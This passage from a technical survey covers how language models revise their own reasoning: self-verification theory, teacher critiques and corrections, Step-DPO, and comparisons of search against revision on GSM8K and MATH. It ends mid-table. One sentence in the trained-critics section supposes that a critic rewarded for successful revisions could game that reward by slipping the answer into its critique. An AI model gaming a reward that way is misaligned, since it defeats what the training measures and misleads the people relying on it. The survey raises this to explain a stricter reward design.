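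The model uses its own wrong solutions to learn when to revise, but it learns how to revise from the dataset's reference solutions, which it did not write.

With Llama-3.2-1B, ReVISE scored 28.1% on GSM8K, compared with 26.2% for rejection-sampling fine-tuning and 22.1% for fine-tuning on the reference solutions. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, the scores in the same order were 33.6%, 30.8% and 27.8%. Doing both stages at once gave only 22.6% on GSM8K, so learning to judge first was important. Revising also worked better than discarding the rejected solution and sampling a new one, which suggests that the model makes some use of its first attempt.

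The model judged solutions moderately well. Given one right and one wrong solution, it rated the right one higher about 76% of the time. Lee and colleagues weighted each vote by the probability of the end marker, as one would with a reward model's score. With eight samples on GSM8K, this gave 33.9% accuracy, compared with 33.2% for an ordinary vote.

ReVISE also improved Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which already scored 48.6% on GSM8K without further training. Fine-tuning on the reference solutions lowered the score to 41.9%, and rejection sampling lowered it to 44.0%, while ReVISE raised it to 52.3%. Lee and colleagues suspect that ReVISE did better because it uses the reference solutions only as corrections after a failed attempt, so training interferes less with the way the model normally answers.

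### How accurate self-verification must be

A judge doesn't have to be very good to help. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, prove this for a simplified model of reasoning. At each step the model proposes a good step with probability μ and then checks it. It wrongly rejects good steps at rate e₋ and wrongly accepts bad steps at rate e₊. After a rejection it tries the step again, for as long as necessary. A bad step that passes makes the final answer wrong. The chance that an accepted step is good has the same form as the share of accepted solutions that are right in best-of-N sampling:

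$$\frac{\mu(1-e_-)}{\mu(1-e_-)+(1-\mu)e_+}$$

This is at least μ exactly when

$$e_- + e_+ \le 1$$

A judge that guesses at random has error rates that add up to 1, so any judge that does better than guessing improves accuracy. Suppose a proposed step is good with probability μ = 0.8, and the judge rejects good steps at rate e₋ = 0.3 and accepts bad ones at rate e₊ = 0.4. An accepted step is then good with probability 0.875. Over ten steps, the chance of a right answer rises from 11% to 26%, and each step takes about 1.6 tries on average.

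Yu and colleagues also consider a version that returns to earlier steps after m consecutive rejections. This improves accuracy further on sufficiently long problems if m is large enough and the model rejects steps more often after a mistake than while it is still on a correct path.

The experiments used very small transformers, with 1 to 16 million parameters, that learned multiplication and Sudoku. Having the models check their steps helped as long as they did not reject too many good ones. Reinforcement learning made the models check more often and raised their accuracy, but barely reduced their checking errors.

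The theorem covers rejecting a step and sampling a new one, which is closer to search than to Self-Refine. Yu and colleagues left out rewriting because their small models could not learn it well. A rewrite starts from the old solution and may keep its mistake, so the condition for rewriting can be stricter. Suppose 60% of drafts are right, and the judge rejects 30% of the right ones and accepts half of the wrong ones. The error rates add up to 0.8, which satisfies the theorem's condition. If a rewrite fixes 10% of the wrong drafts it receives and spoils 20% of the right ones, revision gains 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2.0 points, and loses 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 3.6 points. Accuracy at test time falls by 1.6 points.

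## Revision with feedback from a stronger model

Self-refinement often fails because the model overlooks its own mistakes or proposes the wrong fix. A stronger model, usually called the teacher, can take over part of that work in three ways:

- It can give a verdict on whether a solution is right. The weaker model still has to find and repair the error, so it can learn only from its own successful repairs.
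- It can give a critique that locates or explains the error, and the weaker model then writes the repair. The weaker model learns which step to avoid and what it could have written instead.
- It can write the corrected solution. The weaker model may then learn reasoning it would never have produced, but this makes it hard to tell learning from revision apart from copying the teacher.

### A verdict from GPT-4

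Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, separated the job of judging a solution from the job of repairing it. Their small models, LLaMA-2-13B-chat and Gemma-7B-it, wrote all the training data for repairs themselves:

1. The model samples ten solutions per training problem, and an answer check sorts them into right and wrong.
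2. The model reads a wrong solution beside a right one and comments on each step of the wrong one.
3. The model rewrites the wrong solution using these comments. The pipeline keeps the comments only if they follow the required format and the rewrite is right.
4. The model trains to write a critique of the first error and then a corrected solution, this time without seeing the right solution.

On GSM8K, only 25.5% of LLaMA's critiques and 8.8% of Gemma's passed the filters. At test time, a separate verifier selects the solutions for the model to rewrite. The table shows Gemma's accuracy in per cent with different verifiers. The second test is a set of 181 easy MATH problems.

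| Source of the verdict | GSM8K | Easy MATH problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No revision | 36.3 | 27.1 |
| Verifier trained from Gemma | 36.7 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4 | 42.5 | 39.2 |
| Known answers | 47.4 | 44.2 |

The training for repairs was also necessary. Before it, Gemma reached only 37.7% on GSM8K even with perfect verdicts.

Revision can lower accuracy considerably when the verifier is mediocre. In another experiment, a fine-tuned LLaMA model scored 42.7% on GSM8K before revision. Revision raised this to 46.3% with GPT-4 as the verifier but lowered it to 31.5% with GPT-3.5. The small verifier trained from LLaMA was worse than GPT-3.5 at judging solutions, but it left accuracy almost unchanged, probably because Zhang and colleagues had tuned it to request a revision only when it was confident enough.

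This use of GPT-4 has limited practical value at test time, since GPT-4 solves over 90% of GSM8K problems and could answer the question itself. During data collection, comparing the final answer with the known one usually gives the same verdict without GPT-4. A teacher model is therefore most useful for judging solutions to problems without known answers, or for judging single steps.

Small models may also need less help with judging now. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training small models to verify solutions made them judge their own and other models' solutions much more accurately. Training them only to solve problems improved their judging little and sometimes made it worse.

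### Marking the first wrong step

The critique in Step-DPO consists only of the location of the first error. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, built their training pairs as follows:

1. The policy model solves problems in numbered steps, and the pipeline keeps the solutions with wrong answers.
2. GPT-4 or a person checks the steps in order and marks the first wrong one, which becomes the rejected step.
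3. The policy model samples new continuations from the correct steps before the error. The first step of a continuation that reaches the right answer becomes the preferred step.

GPT-4 or a person can also remove preferred steps that are faulty despite leading to the right answer. Training then uses the same step-level DPO loss that is used for sibling steps from a search tree.

One of their pairs comes from the problem of finding the smallest positive integer x such that x + 4609 and 2104 leave the same remainder when divided by 12.

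| Part of the pair | Reasoning |
| --- | --- |
| Shared beginning | x + 4609 ≡ 2104 (mod 12), so x ≡ 2104 − 4609 = −2505 (mod 12) |
| Rejected next step | Add 12 until the number is positive: −2505 + 12 × 210 = 30 |
| Preferred next step | −2505 ÷ 12 is −208 with remainder −9, and −9 + 12 = 3, so −2505 ≡ 3 (mod 12) |

The rejected step leads to the answer 6, and the preferred one leads to the right answer, 3. Because both steps follow the same beginning, training doesn't penalise the correct work before the error. But the rejected step's only mistake is a sum that should be 15, which would also lead to 3. The loss makes the whole step less likely, so training on this pair also discourages a valid method.

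With 5,000 pairs, Step-DPO raised the MATH accuracy of a fine-tuned Qwen2-72B from 61.7% to 64.1%, while whole-solution DPO raised it to 62.5%. The 7-billion-parameter model improved less, from 54.8% to 55.8% with Step-DPO and to 55.0% with whole-solution DPO. With all 10,000 pairs, Step-DPO raised the larger model's accuracy to 64.7%.

### Corrected solutions

*Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduces LEMA, a method in which GPT-4 does the whole revision. LEMA collects wrong solutions from several models. GPT-4 identifies the first wrong step in each solution, explains the error and rewrites the solution from that step. LEMA then discards corrections that end in a wrong answer.

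In one example, a girl has 80 marbles in her first jar, twice that number in her second and a quarter of that number in her third. The wrong solution adds only 160 and 20 to get 180. GPT-4 identifies the missing first jar and corrects the total to 260. During fine-tuning, the input is the question and the wrong solution, and the loss covers only the correction. At test time, the fine-tuned model answers once and writes no corrections.

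The researchers read 50 of GPT-4's corrections and rated 35 excellent, 11 good and 4 poor. When GPT-3.5 wrote the corrections instead, nearly half of 20 were poor. For LLaMA-2-70B, adding GPT-4's corrections to ordinary training solutions raised accuracy from 81.4% to 83.5% on GSM8K and from 23.6% to 25.0% on MATH. LLaMA-2-7B improved from 52.6% to 54.1% on GSM8K and from 8.7% to 9.4% on MATH. These scores are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of 20 saved versions of each model, but averaging the best three gave similar gains. Leaving out the explanations or the corrected solutions reduced the benefit considerably, while leaving out the number of the wrong step made little difference.

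*ToRA* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) trained models to alternate between written reasoning and short programs. The researchers first fine-tuned the models on 16,000 solutions by GPT-4, then broadened the training set in a stage called output space shaping. The fine-tuned models wrote 64 solutions per problem, and the researchers kept the correct ones. They cut the wrong ones off at various lines and had a teacher model finish them, because the beginning of a wrong solution is often sound. The teacher, a 34-billion-parameter CodeLLaMA model fine-tuned on the GPT-4 solutions, wrote no critique and did not need the location of the error.

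The researchers added up to four solutions per problem to the training data, drawn from 233,000 correct samples and 69,000 corrected solutions. This raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 points on GSM8K and 4.0 on MATH. Adding only the models' own correct samples raised it by 2.7 points on average, so most of the gain did not depend on the teacher. The teacher also did not have to be larger than the student. LLaMA-2-70B improved from 47.3% to 49.7% on MATH with completions from a teacher half its size.

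### Training on the critiques themselves

The student can also learn to write critiques itself. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, took 50,000 questions with unreliable answers from the web and had GPT-4o critique each answer. The student receives a question and an answer and learns to produce the critique. At test time, it solves problems directly, although it didn't train on solving them in this stage.

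Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, trained the student to use critiques instead. For each question, the student writes an answer, and the teacher writes a critique and then an improved answer. The student learns to produce the improved answer from the question, its own answer and the critique:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x, y', c)\big]$$

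Here x is the question, y′ the student's answer, c the critique and ŷ the teacher's improved answer. At test time, the student sees only x, so the method relies on the student's training carrying over to questions without critiques.

### Learning from revision or copying the teacher

A model that improves after training on GPT-4's corrections may simply be learning from GPT-4's good solutions. To test this, several of these studies also trained the same student on the teacher's own solutions and compared the results. The table shows accuracy in per cent, on GSM8K in the LEMA rows and averaged over several mathematics benchmarks in the others.

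| Method | Student | Teacher's solutions | Corrections or critiques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEMA | LLaMA-2-70B | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| LEMA | LLaMA-2-13B | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| Writing critiques | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.4 | 57.1 |
| Writing critiques | Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Writing critiques | DeepSeekMath-7B | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Writing critiques | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.7 | 41.5 |
| Using critiques | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.7 | 46.9 |

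The LEMA comparison is the most careful. Both training sets have the same number of tokens and include human and GPT-4 solutions, but only one includes corrections. Adding more GPT-4 solutions raised LLaMA-2-70B only from 82.1% to 82.2%, so the corrections seem to contain something that ordinary solutions do not. An and colleagues also extracted the corrected solutions from the correction data and used them as ordinary training examples. The full corrections still worked better for all five models except LLaMA-2-7B. The gain from corrections is small, though, at 1.4 points on GSM8K for LLaMA-2-70B, or about 18 problems.

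The gains from writing critiques are much larger, but they depend on the student model. Wang and colleagues started from models without instruction tuning. Training on GPT-4o's solutions was a weak baseline for some of them, and left Qwen2.5-7B slightly worse than before. Longer training texts don't explain the gains, since training on shortened critiques still brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 55.2%. When Kapusuzoglu and colleagues tried the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher, it did worse than training on the teacher's solutions. It also lowered the student's score on an instruction-following test from 76.9% to 55.6%. Training on critiques probably disrupts a model that has already been trained to answer questions.

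The paper's own method beat the teacher's solutions by 3.2 points. However, 2.0 of those points come from one benchmark, AMC23, where the difference is four problems out of 40. The trained models also wrote solutions 4.4 times as long on AIME, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning.

Lai and colleagues tested Step-DPO with preferred steps written by GPT-4 instead of the policy model, and accuracy on MATH fell from 55.8% to 55.1%. They argue that the policy model is so unlikely to generate GPT-4's steps that DPO can't easily raise their probability. The difference is only 35 problems out of 5,000, but it's evidence that Step-DPO's gain doesn't come from copying GPT-4. Lai and colleagues did not compare the method with fine-tuning on full GPT-4 solutions.

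ToRA's comparison is less informative, because the models without output space shaping trained only on GPT-4's 16,000 solutions, while the models with it trained on 69,000 solutions in total. In RISE, described earlier, training on a stronger model's answers worked better when the training data included the student's failed attempts.

These results make it unlikely that the gains come only from copying solutions. But in LEMA and both critique methods, the teacher also writes the explanations, so the student may still be learning the teacher's mathematics from a more detailed text. Step-DPO avoids this because the student writes every preferred step. Its gains are only one to three points.

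### Trained critics

A smaller model can learn to write critiques for a larger one. In *RL4F* (2023), the critic was several orders of magnitude smaller than GPT-3, which wrote and revised the answers. GPT-3's parameters stayed fixed, so the method also works with a model that others have deployed.

Later methods train critics on how well their feedback works in revision. CTRL, the method in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), first fine-tunes a critic on critiques written with access to the results of running the code. Reinforcement learning then rewards the critic when the revised program passes its tests. *RefCritic* (2025) applies a similar idea to mathematics, with one reward for judging the solution correctly and another for feedback that improves the revision. In *RefCritic*, supervised fine-tuning alone did not produce sufficiently thorough critiques.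 The trained critic could also locate wrong steps on ProcessBench, although it was trained without step labels.

A critic rewarded for successful revisions could earn the reward by solving the problem and putting the answer in the critique for the other model to copy. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses a stricter reward for tasks without checkable answers. The critique must identify a real weakness, the other model must follow the critique, and the targeted aspect must improve. Training alternates between the two models so that the feedback still suits the other model's abilities as it improves.

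Good feedback helps only if the model receiving it can act on it. *REFINER* (2023) describes cases in which the critic was right but the model receiving the feedback wrote another wrong equation. *ReCrit* (2026) addresses this problem by training the recipient, distinguishing useful corrections from cases in which it gives up a right answer under criticism. With this training, Qwen3.5-4B's average accuracy after feedback on three scientific benchmarks rose from 38.2% to 51.5%, compared with 41.7% for the best of the other training methods.

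### Cost and ceiling

A reward model takes a lot of compute to train but little to run. If Math-Shepherd's training solutions had six steps on average, labelling them took about 21 million rollouts. A teacher needs no such preparation, but it has to read a solution and write a response for every critique. This was manageable for Step-DPO's 10,000 pairs, but it would take far more compute in a search that scores hundreds of candidates per problem.

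Reported training compute may not include the teacher's computation. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 8 GPU-hours and reached an average of 50.2% on five benchmarks, while a reinforcement-learning method reached 50.9% with 1,152 GPU-hours. The 8 GPU-hours do not include the computation GPT-4o used to write 50,000 critiques. Licences can also be an obstacle, and they prevented Kapusuzoglu and colleagues from using GPT-4o directly.

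When the policy model changes, a reward model can become outdated, but a general-purpose teacher can give feedback on the new mistakes without further training.

The methods also differ in which problems they can produce training data for. A reward model can only choose among solutions that the policy model writes, so it can't produce data for a problem the policy never solves. Step-DPO has a similar limit, though starting from the last correct step may make success more likely. A teacher that writes corrected solutions can produce data for problems the policy never solves, but only if the teacher can solve them. On MATH training problems, GPT-4 corrected 37.5% of LLaMA-2-70B's wrong solutions and 26.9% of GPT-3.5's, but only 8.0% of its own. An and colleagues note that GPT-4's mistakes come from harder problems, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-4's success rate also fell sharply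 as difficulty increased, so corrections are scarcest on the problems where training data is hardest to collect.

Teacher models also become obsolete. GPT-4 scored 42.5% on MATH in 2023, less than half the current score of the small Qwen3-4B-Instruct. A pipeline that relied on GPT-4's mathematical ability would do little to improve Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

### Without a stronger model

The strongest available model has no teacher, but some of these methods still work if an answer check or program tests can replace the teacher's judgement. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues had small models write their own critiques using a correct solution as a hint, which requires the model to solve the problem at least once. CTRL gets its feedback from running code.

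The critic can also be weaker than the model it helps. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model critiques a strong model's answers, and the strong model revises them. A critique enters the training data only if the revised answer is right and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness. This check matters because a strong model may reach the right answer despite a vague or irrelevant critique.

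A trained process reward model can also judge steps in place of the teacher. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses one instead of the humans or GPT-4 that Step-DPO relies on. The reward model scores every step, so training uses the whole solution instead of only the first error. This removes the need for a stronger model, but the reward model's mistakes end up in the training data.

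## Accuracy compared: search against revision

Most experiments on search compare it with simpler sampling, and most experiments on revision compare the last draft with the first. Few compare search with revision directly, and a difference in accuracy can easily come from something other than the method. A fair comparison keeps four things equal:

- The policy model. If researchers fine-tune a model to revise, the search should start from a model with comparable training.
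- The generation budget, which should include critiques and written verdicts as well as solutions.
- Access to right answers. Huang and colleagues found that revision raised accuracy only when the loop stopped at the right answer, which requires information that nobody has at test time.
- The choice of the final solution. A search usually returns the solution that a reward model prefers, while a revision loop often returns the last one it wrote. Part of the difference between them may therefore come from the selection.

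The conclusion can depend on whether the methods being compared use the same number of tokens. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested Self-Refine with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K. Three rounds of critique and rewriting took seven calls to the model and 1,784 generated tokens per question, while a single answer took 292 tokens. Both scored 72.0%. A majority vote over independent samples, using as many tokens as Self-Refine, scored 78.3%. Even if Self-Refine had scored 75%, beating the single answer by 3 points, it would still have been 3.3 points below the vote.

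Researchers also measure compute in different units. Counting solutions leaves out the critiques, and counting generated tokens leaves out the compute used to reread earlier drafts. When Mirzaei's models judged eight of their own solutions, they read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token they wrote. With voting, the ratio was only 0.22 to 0.37, because the model reads only the question.

### A model trained to revise

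Snell and colleagues studied revision alongside beam search, with the same PaLM 2-S* model and the same 500 MATH problems. Prompting a model to correct itself had worked poorly in earlier research, so they trained a revision model:

1. Sample 64 solutions to each training problem independently and discard those without a valid answer.
2. For each right solution, choose at random how many wrong ones to place before it, from zero to four.
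3. Directly before the right solution, place the wrong one that differs from it by the fewest character edits. Choose any others at random.
4. Train the model to write the right solution, with the wrong ones as context.

The third step should teach the model to edit an attempt instead of ignoring it and starting again. For the kennel problem, a wrong solution that correctly finds 21 kilograms a day but then multiplies by 5 would pair well with the right solution, since they differ only in the last line. The RISE method avoids artificial pairings by collecting real sequences of attempts, but this would have taken too much computation in Snell and colleagues' setup.

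The revision model's training examples contain only wrong earlier attempts, whereas at test time some earlier attempts are right. The model turned about 38% of right answers into wrong ones at the next attempt. When 20% of answers are right, fixing about 10% of the wrong ones is enough to offset this loss. The model's average accuracy rose gradually over the chain of attempts, even beyond the four earlier attempts it had seen in training. For longer chains, the researchers kept only the latest four attempts in its context.

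They chose the final answer from the whole chain to avoid losing right answers, using either a majority vote or an outcome reward model (ORM). They trained this ORM for the revision model because the process reward model (PRM) from their search experiments worked less well on the revision model's solutions. With either selection method, a chain of N revisions narrowly beat N independent solutions from the same revision model. Giving the ORM the earlier attempts as input helped slightly, but revision stayed ahead without them.

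Snell and colleagues then divided a budget of 128 solutions between parallel chains and successive revisions. When the ORM chose the answer, accuracy was highest with a single long chain on the easiest problems and with several shorter chains on harder ones. This fits their view that revision refines an approach that is roughly right, while independent attempts can try different approaches. With majority voting, the division made little difference on easy problems. Using the best division for each difficulty group gave better accuracy with 64 solutions than independent sampling gave with 256. As in their search experiments, this comparison leaves out the computation needed to measure difficulty.

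Search and revision each reduced computation by up to about three-quarters, but the two reductions aren't comparable because the search experiments used a prompted base model and a process reward model, while the revision experiments used a fine-tuned model and an outcome reward model. Snell and colleagues did not compare beam search with revision under the same conditions.

They also tried to improve the revision model by training it on its own right answers with the ReST-EM method. They collected chains of up to five attempts and stopped each at the first right answer. After this training, further revisions substantially lowered accuracy. The researchers suspect that these chains strengthened misleading patterns in the data. Kumar and colleagues got a similar result in experiments with successful corrections, so training on chains that end in a right answer doesn't necessarily teach a model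 to revise well.

### How accurate the judge has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, compared three methods using the same policy model, CodeLlama-13B. In best-of-N, the model wrote five programs and a judge chose one. In revision, the model rewrote the best program for up to ten rounds, with five new versions in each round. In a form of Monte Carlo tree search, the model added one line or clause at a time. They tested the methods on GSM8K, with solutions in Python, and on two sets of database questions, Spider and Bird, which the model answered by writing queries.

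To control the judge's accuracy, the researchers scored each program using the right answers, then flipped a chosen share of the scores. When the judge was right at most 80% of the time, tree search did worse than revision and best-of-N. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and overtook both. Revision was usually no better than best-of-N until the judge was perfect.

Tree search probably needs such an accurate judge because the judge's errors accumulate, whereas best-of-N uses the judge's scores only once. If a search depends on six independent judgements in a row, a judge with 90% accuracy gets all six right 53% of the time, and one with 80% accuracy only 26%.

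Next, they replaced the simulated judge with language models that were given the result of running each program. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the three methods with these judges and with a perfect one.

| Test and judge | Best-of-5 | Revision | Tree search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spider, fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B | 70.3 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Spider, perfect judge | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 |
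| Bird, fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B | 23.7 | 26.3 | 21.7 |
| Bird, perfect judge | 27.0 | 32.7 | 29.3 |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K, perfect judge | 64.1 | 66.0 | 73.0 |

With the language-model judges, neither revision nor tree search was significantly better than best-of-5 on any test. Both also used much more computation with these judges. A Bird question took about 17 seconds with best-of-5, 50 to 85 seconds with revision and four and a half minutes with tree search. Tree search was so slow that its GSM8K figures come from only 100 of the 500 problems.

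The judge also caused many of revision's failures. On Spider, best-of-5 correctly answered 37 questions that revision got wrong. In 15 of them, revision had found the right query, but the judge scored a later, wrong one higher.

These results don't rule out a larger benefit from a trained PRM. The judges here answered "Yes" or "No" about a finished program, so tree search had to complete every partial program before scoring it. Language models struggled to judge partial programs directly. GPT-4 was too expensive for the full comparison, but it was a better judge on GSM8K, where it preferred the right program in 93.8% of pairs, compared with 72.1% for GPT-3.5 under the same conditions.

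### Equal token budgets

Mirzaei's main experiment compares seven methods with majority voting at the same number of generated tokens. It uses Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH500. Self-Refine, which rewrites one solution three times, resembles the revision route. A self-judged version of best-of-8, which asks the model to pick the best of its own solutions, resembles the search route. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 in per cent.

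| Model | One answer | Self-Refine | Vote at Self-Refine's cost | Self-judged best-of-8 | Vote at best-of-8's cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 | 46.7 | 54.8 |
| 3B | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 | 52.0 | 66.1 |
| 7B | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 | 71.3 | 73.7 |

Self-Refine was never better than a single answer on this test, although it used about five or six times as many tokens. In 36 comparisons across all methods, models and tests, no method was significantly better than voting, and in ten of them the method was significantly worse.

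Self-judged selection trailed voting by more than Self-Refine did for the two smaller models, but by less for the largest. The main problem at the small sizes was poor judging. When Mirzaei took the most common answer from the same eight solutions instead of asking the 3-billion-parameter model to choose, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 69.3%. The smallest model chose the first solution about three-quarters of the time. At 7 billion parameters, the model's choice was nearly as accurate as voting, at 71.3% against 72.7%, while Self-Refine remained 6.3 points behind a vote using the same compute. This suggests that selection benefits more than rewriting as models improve, although 150 questions leave a lot of uncertainty. The result applies only to untrained judges, since none of the methods used a reward model.

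### Reasoning models

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that independent solutions did better than the same number of successive ones on AIME 2025 and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. They compared up to eight solutions of each kind from Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These models reason at length before answering and already correct some of their mistakes as they write, and the experiment tested whether they might also be better at revising a finished solution. On AIME a majority vote chose the answer, and on LiveCodeBench the choice depended on passing tests.

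For mathematics, asking the model to "re-answer" worked better than asking it to find and fix problems in the previous solution. When asked to find and fix problems, the Qwen3 models sometimes became less accurate over successive revisions. Showing the model only its latest solution instead of the whole history also helped slightly.

Gu and colleagues tested three explanations for the gap:

- Independent sampling has the benefit of a vote or another selection method. But when the researchers applied the same selection to successive solutions, the gap remained. Even with perfect selection it did not close, and in some cases it widened.
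- Successive solutions have longer inputs. But adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant program code before a question did not lower Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy.
- Successive solutions explore less. The evidence supported this explanation. The models wrote much shorter reasoning when they could see earlier solutions, and their new solutions were more similar to one another than independent ones were. In one AIME problem, Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth solutions repeated the same wrong argument in nearly the same words.

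The comparison is also somewhat unfair to revision because revision explores less. Gu and colleagues compared equal numbers of solutions, but revision's successive solutions contained less reasoning, so it probably used fewer tokens. Its disadvantage could be smaller if both methods used the same number of tokens.

*The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports the opposite result at equal token budgets. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, successive refinement beat self-consistency by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points at every budget from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per question. The experiment forced the model to use the full budget, which prevents the short, repetitive revisions that Gu and colleagues observed. The budgets were also small, so independent solutions that split the tokens may each have been too short for a hard question, while successive attempts could build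 on earlier work. These conditions could explain the difference from the results on AIME, but the two experiments also used different models and subjects, so neither cause is certain.

### Revision with reliable feedback

In all these comparisons except the simulations with a perfect judge, the model had to decide whether to change its answer without knowing whether it was right. During data collection, an answer check or a program test often identifies the failures, and revision does better under those conditions.

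Gu and colleagues gave their models the error messages from every test of a program, including the hidden tests that determine the final score. With this feedback, successive attempts caught up with independent ones for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation, but not for the 7-billion-parameter one. With only the public tests, a chain of attempts could stop at a program that passed them but failed the hidden ones, or get stuck on one error. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 5th, 7th and 8th attempts contained the same code.

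*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compares repairing a program after an error message with sampling a new one. Repair solved at least as many HumanEval programming problems as resampling for three of four models, but resampling solved more for the 8-billion-parameter model. Repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens with all four. Repair always used the most likely tokens, while resampling drew tokens randomly, so the error messages may not explain the whole difference.

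*ReAPO* (2026) includes a similar test in mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B-Base either made k independent attempts at each AIME 2025 problem, or made k/2 attempts and tried again after each one that failed an answer check. At very small budgets, independent attempts solved slightly more problems. At large budgets, retrying did better, needing about 1.7 times fewer attempts to match the share of problems that 2,048 independent attempts solved. This share, called coverage, directly affects how many problems can contribute training data.

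Whether revision saves computation on a problem depends on how often a fresh attempt would succeed. Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and a critique and rewrite together use as much computation as two fresh attempts. Two fresh attempts have a 19% chance of producing at least one right solution, so revision is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 19% of the time. On a problem where fresh attempts succeed only 1% of the time, the threshold is just under 2%. Revision therefore has the most potential on problems the model rarely solves, provided its critiques are still useful there.

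### Adding revised solutions to self-training

Few researchers have fine-tuned the same model separately on data from search and data from revision, then tested it without either method. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, for example, compared ReST-MCTS* only with methods that do not revise.

Dou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Re-ReST*, tested what revised solutions add to ordinary self-training. Their models were mostly language agents, which take actions such as searching Wikipedia as well as writing out their reasoning. The method works as follows:

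1. The policy model makes three attempts at each training task, and the successful ones go into the training set.
2. A second model, called the reflector, reads each failed attempt with feedback such as test results, and revises it once.
3. Successful revisions also go into the training set.
4. The policy model trains on both groups. At test time it answers alone.

The reflector starts from the same pretrained model as the policy, so no stronger model is involved. It first trains on the policy's failed attempts paired with successful attempts at the same tasks, and on its own successful revisions. The table shows the results as percentages. ALFWorld contains household tasks in a text-based environment, MBPP contains basic Python problems, and GQA contains questions about images, which the model answers by writing programs.

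| Test and model | Before training | Self-training | With revisions added | Training tasks solved by sampling | Training tasks solved with revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA, Llama-2-13B | 20.0 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 37.1 | 50.8 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-2-7B | 8.9 | 37.3 | 51.4 | 11.2 | 48.0 |
| MBPP, CodeLlama-13B | 48.6 | 54.5 | 56.4 | 66.9 | 77.3 |
| GQA, CodeLlama-13B | 40.9 | 41.9 | 42.6 | 44.7 | 55.7 |

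Revisions improved every result. The gain was by far the largest on ALFWorld, where sampling had solved the fewest training tasks. Elsewhere it was about two points or less, and the two points on HotpotQA amount to ten of 500 questions. Llama-3-8B gained slightly more on HotpotQA, rising from 34.4% with ordinary self-training to 36.8% with revisions.

Dou and colleagues also checked whether more sampling would have the same effect as revision. Three attempts with one revision each produce at most six solutions, so they tried up to six independent attempts per HotpotQA question. The extra attempts solved more training questions, but fewer than the reflector did, and the resulting fine-tuned model levelled off at a lower accuracy than the model trained with revisions. This comparison controls well for the number of solutions, but not for the computation used to train the reflector. Without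 that training, the reflector raised the share of solved questions only to 43.7%, and the policy model's accuracy reached 28.8%.

The reflector also had more information than the policy model, since it could read the results of the failed attempt. Some of its advantage may come from that feedback rather than from rewriting. The independent attempts had only an answer check and no reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how revision compares with search guided by one. It also didn't test mathematics.

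Revision helped more on HotpotQA when training used DPO. Using the reflector's successful revisions as additional preferred solutions in the preference pairs raised accuracy to 31.0%, compared with 28.0% for self-training with DPO but without revisions.

At test time, the reflector helped even without information about which answers were wrong. Voting over three attempts plus a revision of each scored 32.0% on HotpotQA, while voting over six attempts scored 30.8%, or six fewer questions correct.

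### Pairs from selection and pairs from revision

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of the two kinds of training data. It uses Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the model must work out from people's statements who always tells the truth and who always lies. The models were trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with two to eight.

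In one method, SimpleSE, the model writes eight solutions to a puzzle and judges each one 16 times. With a threshold of 0.6, a solution counts as right if at least ten verdicts are favourable, and as wrong if at least ten are unfavourable. The method discards the rest, pairs right solutions with wrong ones, and trains the model on the pairs with DPO.

The other method, RevisionSE, has the model write feedback on a solution and revise it, for up to four rounds. It forms a pair only when the model judges a solution wrong and its revision right. The revision is then the preferred solution, and the version before it is the rejected one.

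Neither method has access to right answers, and both use the model itself as the judge instead of a trained reward model. For comparison, Qi and colleagues also trained on pairs of sampled solutions that they had sorted by checking the answers. The table shows the trained models' average accuracy in per cent when they answered each puzzle once, with the standard deviation over four random seeds in brackets.

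| Model | Before training | Pairs from self-verification | Pairs from revision | Pairs from an answer check |
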